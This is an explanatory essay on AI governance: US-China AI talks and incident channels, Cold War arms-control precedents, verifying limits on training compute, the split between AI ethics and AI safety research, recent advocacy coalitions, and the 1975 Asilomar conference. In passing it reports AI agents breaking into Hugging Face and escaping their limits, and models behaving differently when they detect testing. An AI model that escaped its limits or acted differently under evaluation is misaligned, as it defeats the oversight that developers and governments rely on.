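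The hotline between Washington and Moscow came out of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Eight months later the two governments agreed to connect their capitals by teleprinter. They encrypted the line with a Norwegian machine that anyone could buy, so neither had to show the other its codes. In June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty by mistake, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the US planes taking off nearby were only going to help the ship.

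American and Soviet warships were following each other closely enough to collide when the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in 1972. It required captains to keep a safe distance, signal their intentions and refrain from simulating attacks on each other's ships. In *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), Sean Lynn-Jones judged that the agreement had worked. Both navies risked losing sailors in a collision, each could see whether the other was obeying, and officers met every year to review complaints. The agreement did not limit the size of either navy.

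Sharing safety technology was harder. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks why the US helped some nuclear rivals secure their weapons but not others. In the early 1960s, American officials let the Soviet Union know about permissive action links, locks that stop anyone without a code from setting off a weapon, because they wanted Moscow to have them too. In the 1990s, American laboratories worked directly with Russian ones to protect nuclear material, but the US declined to share its weapon locks with China.

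Ding's explanation is partly technical. A government can share a simple device by explaining the idea, without showing its own version. For more complex devices, engineers have to teach the know-how in person, which may reveal how the weapon itself works. Governments are more willing to take that risk when scientists on both sides already trust each other, as American and Russian scientists did by the 1990s after years of contact between their laboratories.

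### AI summits and the United Nations

Governments began to discuss the dangers of advanced AI together at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries, including the US and China, and the European Union recognised that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to keep talking and to support shared research, but accepted no limits. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, agreed to test new models before release.

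In 2024 the US and China also each proposed a resolution on AI at the UN General Assembly and co-sponsored the other's. The General Assembly adopted both resolutions, but neither was binding.

Governments were more divided at the Paris summit in February 2025. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the US and Britain refused. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned in Paris against excessive regulation and against working with authoritarian governments on AI. The British government objected instead that the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

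In February 2026 both of them endorsed the declaration of the next summit, in New Delhi, as did China and more than 80 other governments and international bodies. The declaration was easier to endorse because it was voluntary and dealt more with spreading the benefits of AI than with catastrophic risk. Even so, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, rejected global governance of AI at the summit.

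The UN has meanwhile created two permanent bodies. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise the evidence on AI every year, and a Global Dialogue in which all member states can discuss it. It scheduled the first two meetings of the dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. When the Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the US and Paraguay against. Both bodies give smaller countries a chance to be heard, but neither can make binding rules. Both also deal only with non-military AI, so they can do little about military uses, the risk that worries Washington and Beijing most.

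### The US-China talks

American and Chinese officials first met specifically to discuss AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They had more success on a narrower question that November in Lima, where Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting.

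The Geneva talks had no second round before Donald Trump returned to office. He and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks between their governments, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators were suspicious and thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared that China was pulling ahead. The experiments on reactive devaluation would lead us to expect roughly this reaction, although the chip controls also gave the commentators a reason for suspicion.

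American and Chinese officials discussed AI in September, during a round of trade negotiations in the US. China's commerce ministry called this the "first dialogue on AI" under the trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the American side proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. A few days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

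The American and Chinese announcements matched closely, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" and *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, used "artificial intelligence". More importantly, neither defined the main term, "incident". Stan points out that the White House did not say what would count as one, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. If an AI agent from an American company broke into a Chinese website and did no damage, American officials could reasonably either report it or say nothing.

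The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, according to The New Indian Express's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties*. The memorandum could matter as much as the AI channel, since an AI system might start a military crisis without anyone realising at first that AI was the cause.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had pushed for the channel, gave the fullest account of American aims in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the United States and China to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

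### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control. According to the Chinese account of the meeting, there would be more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders announced no major breakthrough.

The next day, Bessent praised a more specific agreement on military AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included it. So the only public evidence for the agreement is one participant's description, though it fits what Xi said about human control in general.

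Bessent also described the agreement in two ways. In quotations published by The Straits Times, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might cover only the order to start a campaign, which no government is likely to leave to a machine anyway. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work in practice, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

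Even under the stricter version, an officer could have only ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation. The officer would be involved in the decision, but might have no real chance to question it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions humans must make. He said China's army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its enemies.

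Officials have moved more slowly than the presidents. Both governments promised another exchange by the end of November, but by then they appear not to have announced any formal session apart from the leaders' own meeting, so the September discussion may still be the only one. The trade talks are also an awkward place to discuss AI risk, because a government bargaining over tariffs and chips in the same negotiations may hold back on safety to get a better deal on something else.

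### What scientists can do when governments won't

Chinese and Western scientists have also held their own talks, which depend less on relations between the two governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in England in October 2023. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross. For example, AI should not copy or improve itself without human approval, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. A later meeting, in Venice, described AI safety as a global public good.

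The meetings resemble Pugwash in useful ways. Participants speak for themselves, most understand the technology, and a few advise their governments. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, for example, has taken part in the dialogues and led an official Chinese committee on AI governance. But much of the latest knowledge about AI belongs to frontier developers, which compete commercially in a way that the early Pugwash scientists' employers did not. The developers' employees can't freely discuss that knowledge with a competitor, let alone a foreign rival.

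The International AI Safety Report summarises what researchers know about AI's abilities and risks and records their disagreements, but does not recommend policies. The governments at Bletchley commissioned it, and Yoshua Bengio leads the group of about 100 experts who write it. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. About 30 countries, including China, nominated people to advise on the first edition.

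A shared report on the evidence could also narrow the disagreements about risk that inspections cannot settle. A government that doubts the danger may change its mind if its own experts helped assess it. The report is unlikely to settle the largest disagreements, though, because its authors disagree about them too.

### Which topics can rivals share?

Cold War governments cooperated most easily when they gave away little by doing so. The same test suggests an order for AI:

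| Topic | What a government gives away | What a cheat could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | The fact that something went wrong, and perhaps which system failed | Some embarrassment avoided |
| Testing methods | Some idea of what its models can do and what it fears | Better models, if the tests also help with training |
| Misuse by third parties | How it found out, and which hackers it tolerates | Continued use of those hackers |
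| Limits on development | Access to its data centres, and possibly its lead | Perhaps a decisive advantage |

Sharing warnings requires the least trust because a government loses little even if its rival never shares any in return. In the earlier stag hunt, a company that cooperated alone got 0, and the trust threshold was two thirds. If cooperating alone got it 3.5 instead, close to the 4 it got when neither cooperated, the threshold would fall to one fifth.

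A rival may still not believe a warning. Suppose an American AI agent gets into a Chinese power company's network, and Chinese officials consider an attack and an accident equally likely. If Washington calls it an accident only after they complain, they learn nothing, because an attacker would say the same. But suppose Washington would warn China before it noticed anything after 60% of accidents and only 5% of attacks. After such a warning, Chinese officials should put the chance of an attack at about 8%. A warning channel therefore works best when a government admits the problem early, while it might still hope to hide it.

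Calls between rival governments during a crisis also depend on the other side answering. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. If governments agreed in advance which incidents require a call and who takes it, refusing one would be harder to excuse.

Testing methods are the next candidate for cooperation because governments can share some of them as ideas, much as American officials did with the first weapon locks. A method for finding out whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested would help both sides without threatening either. A detailed test of whether a model can help someone make a virus is more sensitive, since the questions and answers may themselves be dangerous. Governments could begin by comparing what they test for and how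 they report results, while keeping the most dangerous material to themselves.

Misuse by third parties looks like the easiest topic for cooperation. According to The New Indian Express, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that Trump and Xi had agreed to jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Cooperation against terrorists seems much more promising than cooperation against hackers, since neither government wants terrorists to have biological weapons, but the two may disagree about who is misusing AI in other cases. Bessent has said that people are using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, and a government may protect a hacker whom its rival calls a criminal. Warning a rival about a plot can also reveal a spy or a tapped phone.

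### What a limit on development would require

An agreement to limit development would do the most to prevent a loss of control, but it is the hardest of the four to check. In the arms treaties of the 1970s, the US and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers, partly because satellites could count them. AI models are harder to count because they are files that a developer can copy in minutes. Most proposals therefore focus on the specialised chips that developers need to train them.

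Suppose a treaty banned any training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations. Inspectors would have to know where all the large collections of chips were, including any secret ones. They would also have to know what the chips were doing, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions.

Small sites make the first task difficult. An Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022, can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second in training. A data centre with 100,000 of them would reach the limit in about a month. One with 10,000 would take nearly ten months, but would need only about 14 megawatts of electricity, which makes it much harder to distinguish from other industrial sites. If researchers found a way to train an equally capable model with half the calculations, the smaller site could do it in less than five months without breaking the limit. The treaty would have to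 lower the limit as methods improved, and the parties would have to agree on the size of each reduction.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a partial solution for checking how a developer had trained an AI model. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would later tell inspectors how it had trained the model, and the inspectors would repeat small parts of the training to check that they got the same snapshots. This could expose a false account of what a chip had done, but only if the inspectors knew about the chip. They would also need to see training data and methods that a rival would want to copy, so the checks would have to take place on equipment that both sides trusted.

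Governments can secretly break agreements that have no system for checking compliance. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after joining. From outside, a laboratory that makes weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines. It is similarly hard to tell what a data centre is being used for, though data centres are easier to find because they need a lot of power and many chips, which come from only a few factories.

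Inspectors would also have to find a hidden training run before it finished. If a run took three months and a search usually took six, rivals might still accept the risk if breaking the ceiling would put a cheater only slightly ahead. They would be much less likely to accept it if the ceiling blocked a system that either of them thought could win a war.

### Why neither government wants to slow down

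American officials say they object both to losing the lead and to international control. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. By 20 November he was announcing joint guardrails with Xi because the technology "may be too super", according to KJZZ. But Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that he also said "Whoever wins SI wins" at the same press conference. In Shenzhen, he had rejected "any form of globalist regulation". Kratsios, who had welcomed dialogue with China, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan.

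China's government speaks more favorably of international rules, but it objects to rules that would hold China back. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it said that all countries have an equal right to develop AI and opposed exclusive groups that obstruct others. Xi told Trump in September that they should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected when Washington tightened its chip controls again three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, told Global Times that the US seems to want to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage.

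Better inspections would not settle which limits on AI development the US and China should agree to. Suppose that American models are six months ahead. If both countries pause for six months, the US keeps its lead. If they agree not to go beyond the level that American models have already reached, only the US has to stop, and China catches up in six months. The US would prefer the first agreement and China the second, even if both were equally afraid of losing control of AI, so they would have to bargain over the terms as rivals before they could cooperate.

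### Do talks bind anyone?

Governments have issued a declaration at one summit after another, but sceptics say none has stopped a country from building anything. Each president could also have got what he wanted from the Shenzhen meeting even if it made AI no safer. James Chen, a professor in Taiwan, said that Trump "desperately needed a win" after his party's losses in the midterms, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. An economist quoted in The Straits Times said that China needed to stop the spiral of new export controls.

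Talks between rival governments can do harm if they become an excuse to delay action. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, and says this cannot wait until 2027. An official who preferred to do nothing could reply that Congress should not weaken the American position during negotiations with China.

The Cold War gives sceptics more support than people who cite it as a model of cooperation often admit. The hotline and the rules for warships did not slow the arms race. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the Soviet nuclear stockpile grew almost tenfold between 1963 and 1986. This should discourage anyone who expects an incident channel to lead naturally to limits on AI.

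But those agreements were only meant to keep the two sides from starting a war by accident while they competed. An AI channel that did the same would be worth having, and it would not stop any government from passing a safety law at home. The sceptics' complaint is fairer when officials present such a channel as a control on the technology itself.

The present arrangement is also less durable than the naval one. American and Soviet officers kept meeting every year through changes of leader and some very bad periods in relations. According to CNA, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge, but Trump has two years left in office. Neither country would lose any of its lead by agreeing on a written definition of an incident and a fixed date for officials to meet. If they can't agree on those, they are unlikely to agree on inspecting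 each other's data centres.

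## Can people with different worries about AI work together?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other critics of the AI industry objected that the letter focused on imaginary future minds and overlooked what companies were already doing to workers, artists and marginalised groups.

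Writers often describe the disagreement over AI's risks as a dispute between AI ethics and AI safety. Researchers in AI ethics mostly study harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, surveillance and the mistreatment of workers who label training data. Researchers in AI safety mostly study misuse of advanced systems and loss of control over them.

The dispute grew sharper during 2023. In May leading scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June the editors of the journal Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday", in an editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*. On the safety side, *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) argued that attention to one danger of AI increases attention to similar ones. It also suggested that a safe superintelligence might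 help solve every other threat to humanity's survival. That argument was unlikely to reassure the critics, because people harmed by AI today would have to wait for a machine that may never exist.

### Why the two fields grew apart

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace AI safety and AI ethics to different disciplines. AI safety began with philosophers such as Nick Bostrom, who asked what a machine far cleverer than people might do. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, made the question a moral priority, and its donors paid for much of the early research. AI ethics drew on law, applied ethics and the social study of technology, and relied more on universities and on foundations concerned with civil rights.

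The fields also rely on different evidence. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The worst program got about 35% of darker-skinned women wrong, while none got more than 1% of lighter-skinned men wrong. Safety researchers can't measure the risk of an AI takeover this way, so they use theory, forecasts and tests that give a model the chance to misbehave. The difference has narrowed since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because researchers can now study a real case of AI systems escaping their limits.

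Safety researchers and ethics researchers blame different things when AI does harm. If a hospital's AI system gives poor patients worse advice, a safety researcher may ask whether the developer trained it to pursue the wrong goal. An ethics researcher is more likely to ask who decided to use it, whose records it learned from and who profits. Some ethics researchers also suspect that talk of extinction helps AI companies by making their products sound very powerful. Some engineers complain that they cannot turn a call for "justice" into instructions for building a model.

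### How often do they work together?

Roytburg and Miller looked for the division in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among researchers with more than one paper, they found that 83.1% of co-authorships stayed within one field. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each field, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the fields at random.

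Some of their other figures make the division look less severe. They classed 51% of the researchers in this network as mixed, because those researchers' papers used terms from both fields. They also stress that contact between the fields depends on a few people, since the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains linking the two. But the figure was 86.4% when the field labels were random, so this dependence seems to have little to do with the split between ethics and safety.

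Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had an AI model grade how far 3,536 papers engaged with the other field. About 95% did not engage with it seriously. Of the rest, 72 mentioned the other field's concerns but kept to their own, 59 tried to connect the two, and 32 (under 1% of all the papers) attacked the other side. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call the lack of engagement a deliberate refusal, which seems too strong, since a paper on bias in hiring has no obvious reason to discuss AI agents escaping human control. Because so few papers were openly hostile, the quarrel of 2023 may be a poor guide to how most researchers behave.

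### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The claim that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's immediate harms could be about what people worry about or about what institutions do. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether it changes what people worry about. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 3,000 people split equally between the US and Britain in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. The samples were balanced for gender and political ideology, though people had chosen to join the survey panel.

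Participants in the main groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, all about either AI as a threat to humanity's survival, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. In February, participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In May they rated how likely different outcomes were and how much they would matter, and in June they rated all three.

Reading headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently lower their concern about present harms. Even after reading the headlines, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and more likely to do so.

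The May experiment is the only result that suggests reading about extinction distracts people from present harms. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. In June the rating was 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. The published figures for June are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so they count against a fall as large as the one in May.

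These ratings cannot settle the argument about institutions. A person can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, but a foundation cannot spend the same million dollars on both, and a legislative committee that holds a hearing on one has less time for the other. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulators' attention as questions the experiments leave open.

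In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) looked at public and political debate and found largely unsupported the claim that discussing existential risk distracts from AI's present harms. Attention to present harms had held steady or grown while discussion of existential risk increased. This is evidence against a simple version of the claim, but attention to present harms might have grown even faster without that discussion.

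Institutions do sometimes choose between different worries about AI. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias. That looks like the outcome the critics feared. But the government presented the change as a turn towards crime and national security, and fear of extinction was probably not the only reason for it.

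### Agreeing on a measure for different reasons

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2019 that it was a mistake to divide the debate into near-term and long-term camps. Some research, such as work on how a system reaches its decisions, serves both. Governments that learn to regulate today's systems may be better prepared for stronger ones. This gives the two camps a reason to share research, but it doesn't settle what they should do when they want different laws.

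In 2021, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that people who worry about different harms from AI could support the same policy without resolving their deeper disagreement. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Judges, for example, often agree on who should win a case without agreeing on the theory behind the decision. Such an agreement can be fragile, because if circumstances change, the parties' different reasons may lead them to support different policies.

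In 2023 some people on the safety side called for a much broader political alliance and described it as a shared battle. They argued that present harms and future catastrophes have the same source, the power of a few companies to take risks with other people's lives. Both camps should therefore want slower development, less hype and more public scrutiny. The argument works well for companies that rush out faulty products. It works less well when a government uses a small, old system to watch its citizens. A researcher who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence would also fear one built by a public laboratory. People with these different worries may still support the same limits on companies, but they don't agree about the cause of the danger.

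### What would each group want from an audit?

Mandatory outside audits look like an ideal measure for such an agreement. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, an American non-profit, wants them for all frontier developers, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Suppose that a bias researcher, a trade union and a loss-of-control researcher all support an audit law. Given their concerns, they might ask for the following:

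| | Bias researcher | Trade union | Loss-of-control researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Does the system treat some groups worse? | How will it affect jobs, pay and monitoring at work? | Could the model evade the people in charge of it? |
| Systems covered | Any that help decide who gets a job, loan or benefit | Any that an employer uses to manage or replace staff | The most capable models, including unreleased ones |
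| Timing | After release, using data from real decisions | Before the employer introduces the system | During training, and before the developer uses the model itself |
| Who sees the results | The public | Workers' representatives, in time to bargain | A regulator, with a public version that leaves out dangerous details |
| If the system fails | Repair or withdraw it, and compensate people | Renegotiate how the employer uses it | Stop training or restrict the model |

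People with different worries about AI would agree on much of what a law on auditing should include. All of them need auditors who do not depend on the company for other business, a legal right to see data and question staff, and protection for employees who speak to the auditors. A coalition could write those parts of the law quickly.

The disagreement would start over which systems the law covered. A bill that Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 generally defines an advanced AI system as one trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. An audit law with that threshold would suit the loss-of-control researcher. It would not cover a small program that sorts job applications, which is the bias researcher's main concern, and the union would learn nothing from it about how an employer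 used a large model after buying it.

The groups would also disagree about money. If the law funded 100 auditors and each of five frontier developers needed 15, only 25 would be left for the thousands of employers that use AI to hire or manage people. The groups could avoid part of this conflict by giving all auditors the same powers but using two tests to decide which organisations the law covers, one based on a model's capability and the other on what an organisation uses it to decide. They would still have to bargain over the budget, and a government in a hurry might pass only half of the law.

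### The alliances of 2025 and 2026

Broad alliances did form, though their organisers came mostly from the safety side. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute gathered hundreds of public figures behind a call to ban superintelligence until it had strong public support and there was scientific agreement that it was safe. The signatories included Prince Harry, the conservative activist Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser (Combs, 2026, *'Protect what's human'*).

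In January 2026 the institute invited about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans, including union representatives, religious leaders and activists from left and right. It deliberately left out the AI industry, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, which relies on reporting by The Verge. The result was *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). PauseAI, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA signed it. Individual supporters included Yoshua Bengio and Meredith Whittaker, a long-standing critic of the power of technology companies, so the declaration had support from both sides of the division of 2023.

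The Pro-Human AI Declaration's 34 principles address a wide range of worries about AI. They include a conditional ban on superintelligence, labels on AI-generated content and criminal liability for executives whose products do serious harm. InfoCom's *Συμμαχία ηγετών υπογράφει διακήρυξη ζητώντας όρια στην ανάπτυξη της ΤΝ* (2026) also reports calls for off-switches for powerful systems and safety tests for chatbots like those for medicines. Supporters did not need to give the same reasons for backing the declaration. Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a petition page by a left-leaning campaign group, presents it as a defence against billionaires, a description some conservative signatories would probably not use.

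Team Human, a campaign launched on 3 October 2026, has a single demand, "a global slowdown through international agreements". More than 60 online creators, including the science channel Kurzgesagt, led the launch with support from the Center for AI Safety and asked their audiences to sign the call. The campaign wants governments to track specialised chips and set up a watchdog like the one that inspects nuclear sites. Its supporters give different reasons for their support, which is very close to what Stix and Maas had in mind. On Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, one creator says he signed because of the Hugging Face break-in, another cites the environment and a third cites misinformation.

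The creators' channels together have more than 300 million subscriptions. Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) points out that these are not 300 million different people, and that subscribing to a channel is not the same as signing a petition. It also reports that the creators were not paid to sign, though the Center for AI Safety separately sponsored some videos on AI safety. Neither the declaration nor Team Human has yet led to a law. Casar's bill and a similar one from Bernie Sanders would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, but both were still in committee when The Standard described them.

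### Does a broad coalition blur priorities?

The novelist Robin Sloan joined a march in San Francisco in July 2026 because it had one exact demand, that the head of every major AI company promise to pause if all the others credibly did the same. Sloan (2026) writes in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* that he would have stayed away from a march built on the diffuse idea of "AI BAD". A long list of demands also lets a politician grant the easiest one, such as labels on AI-generated pictures, and claim to have answered the whole movement. Allies may also stop correcting each other. A safety researcher who thinks campaigners exaggerate AI's water use might keep quiet to avoid offending them, and the public would be worse informed.

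Supporters of coalitions can reply that a movement can make one demand for many reasons, as Team Human does. This answers Sloan's complaint, but a single demand helps some members much more than others. Slowing the development of new models would directly reduce the risk that worries a loss-of-control researcher. It would do little about misinformation that existing models can already produce, and nothing for someone rejected by an old hiring program.

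Waiting for everyone to agree on priorities is not neutral either. At a meeting on AI governance in February 2026, many participants from poorer countries and from groups that help victims put present harms first. One participant complained of a "tyranny of small differences", in which people agree on aims such as transparency but not on which harms to tackle first. *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* (Tewari and Hickok, 2026) reports that participants wanted to stop waiting for a common definition of safety and work together on the harms that communities already face. That would be practical, but it would also settle the disagreement over priorities in favour of present harms.

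A more honest arrangement would be an open trade, in which safety groups campaign for audits of hiring systems and unions campaign for tests of frontier models. It is hard to tell whether safety groups have begun to do their part. The Future of Life Institute has spent $8 million on advertisements about children and work, which could show real concern for other people's priorities or be the best way to win support for its own. Clearer evidence may come in 2027 if Congress offers to regulate frontier models but not employers. Safety groups that refused to support such a bill without protections for workers would give up something they wanted, and unions would have better reason to trust them.

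## What did broad public processes achieve for earlier technologies?

People with different concerns have negotiated rules for new technologies before, as safety groups and unions would if they bargained over an AI bill. Since the 1970s, scientists, officials, companies and members of the public have done so for genetic engineering, embryo research, the internet and the gases that damaged the ozone layer, and more recently for AI in the European Union. Several of these processes produced rules that have lasted for decades. But the most famous, the Asilomar conference of 1975, was much narrower than people tend to remember.

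### Scientists pause their own research

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Another biologist telephoned Berg in 1971 to object, and Berg postponed that part of the experiment.

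The technique soon became much easier, and in 1973 scientists at a conference in New Hampshire asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the dangers. The Academy put Berg in charge. In July 1974 he and his colleagues asked scientists around the world to defer two kinds of experiment. One could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria or other cells. Scientists stopped this work voluntarily, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991).

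Nobody could punish a laboratory that ignored the moratorium, and molecular biologists competed fiercely to publish first. It probably helped that the moratorium covered only a few experiments and that Berg's group had promised an international meeting within months to decide what to do next.

### Who was at Asilomar?

The meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues count 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from foreign ones and 21 journalists. (Fredrickson lists only 16 journalists.) Berg chose the final guest list. He and the other organisers wanted people who were doing or planning the research, or who knew about its hazards, and did not ask governments to send official delegates. Four lawyers spoke, but nobody on the list represented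 laboratory technicians or people who lived near the laboratories. The journalists had to agree to publish nothing until the conference ended.

Even the scientists lacked some of the relevant expertise. When one panel proposed strict rules, a British bacteriologist asked which of its members had handled germs that could cause an epidemic. The members admitted they had too little experience. The activist group Science for the People sent an open letter asking the scientists to continue the moratorium until the public could take part in the decision. The participants received copies but never formally discussed the letter.

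Participants at the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment. At the lowest, researchers could not eat or smoke in the laboratory, and at the highest, they worked behind air locks and showered before leaving. Riskier experiments also required bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and a few experiments remained on hold. Anthropic later modelled the safety levels in its Responsible Scaling Policy loosely on similar American biosafety levels.

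The evening before the final vote, a law professor explained how courts might hold the scientists liable for accidents. Fredrickson thinks the lawyers' warnings made the scientists more determined to show they could govern themselves. Only four or five people voted against the statement.

The conference had no power to enforce its statement, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, did. A day after the conference, an NIH committee adopted the draft as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The NIH issued its full guidelines in June 1976. At first they bound only NIH-supported research, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). Other federal agencies later adopted them, but attempts in Congress to extend them to private companies failed.

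### What Asilomar left out

People who want scientists to govern themselves often cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, and the Future of Life Institute chose the same site for a 2017 conference on principles for AI. Grace, in a case study for an AI safety institute, describes the 1975 participants as "mostly composed of scientists". Senator Edward Kennedy complained at the time that they "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

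Issues in Science and Technology's *CRISPR Democracy* argues that the participants thought too narrowly about risk. Nobody came from the developing world, and the organisers kept ethics and biological weapons off the agenda. The scientists did not consider what would happen when companies deliberately released modified organisms. Farmers and consumers later raised these questions in the long fight over genetically modified crops.

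This criticism is slightly too harsh. The programme did include a session on ethics and law, although the lawyers talked mostly about regulation and liability. The published statement also warned that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture might cause serious problems. But the participants' only rule for such use was to defer some experiments with more than ten litres of culture.

The exclusion of biological weapons is harder to defend. According to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), the organisers knew many participants were worried about these weapons but feared an alarmist reaction. They said the 1972 convention already covered them. The Soviet Union, which sent scientists to Asilomar, was secretly violating that convention.

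These omissions may also have made agreement possible. Twenty-five years later, many of the original leaders met again and concluded that the conference had succeeded only because the organisers limited it to safety, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015). Shobita Parthasarathy, a scholar of science policy, thinks this set a bad example. In Ford School's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), she says it reinforced the idea that only scientific experts should guide the rules for controversial technologies.

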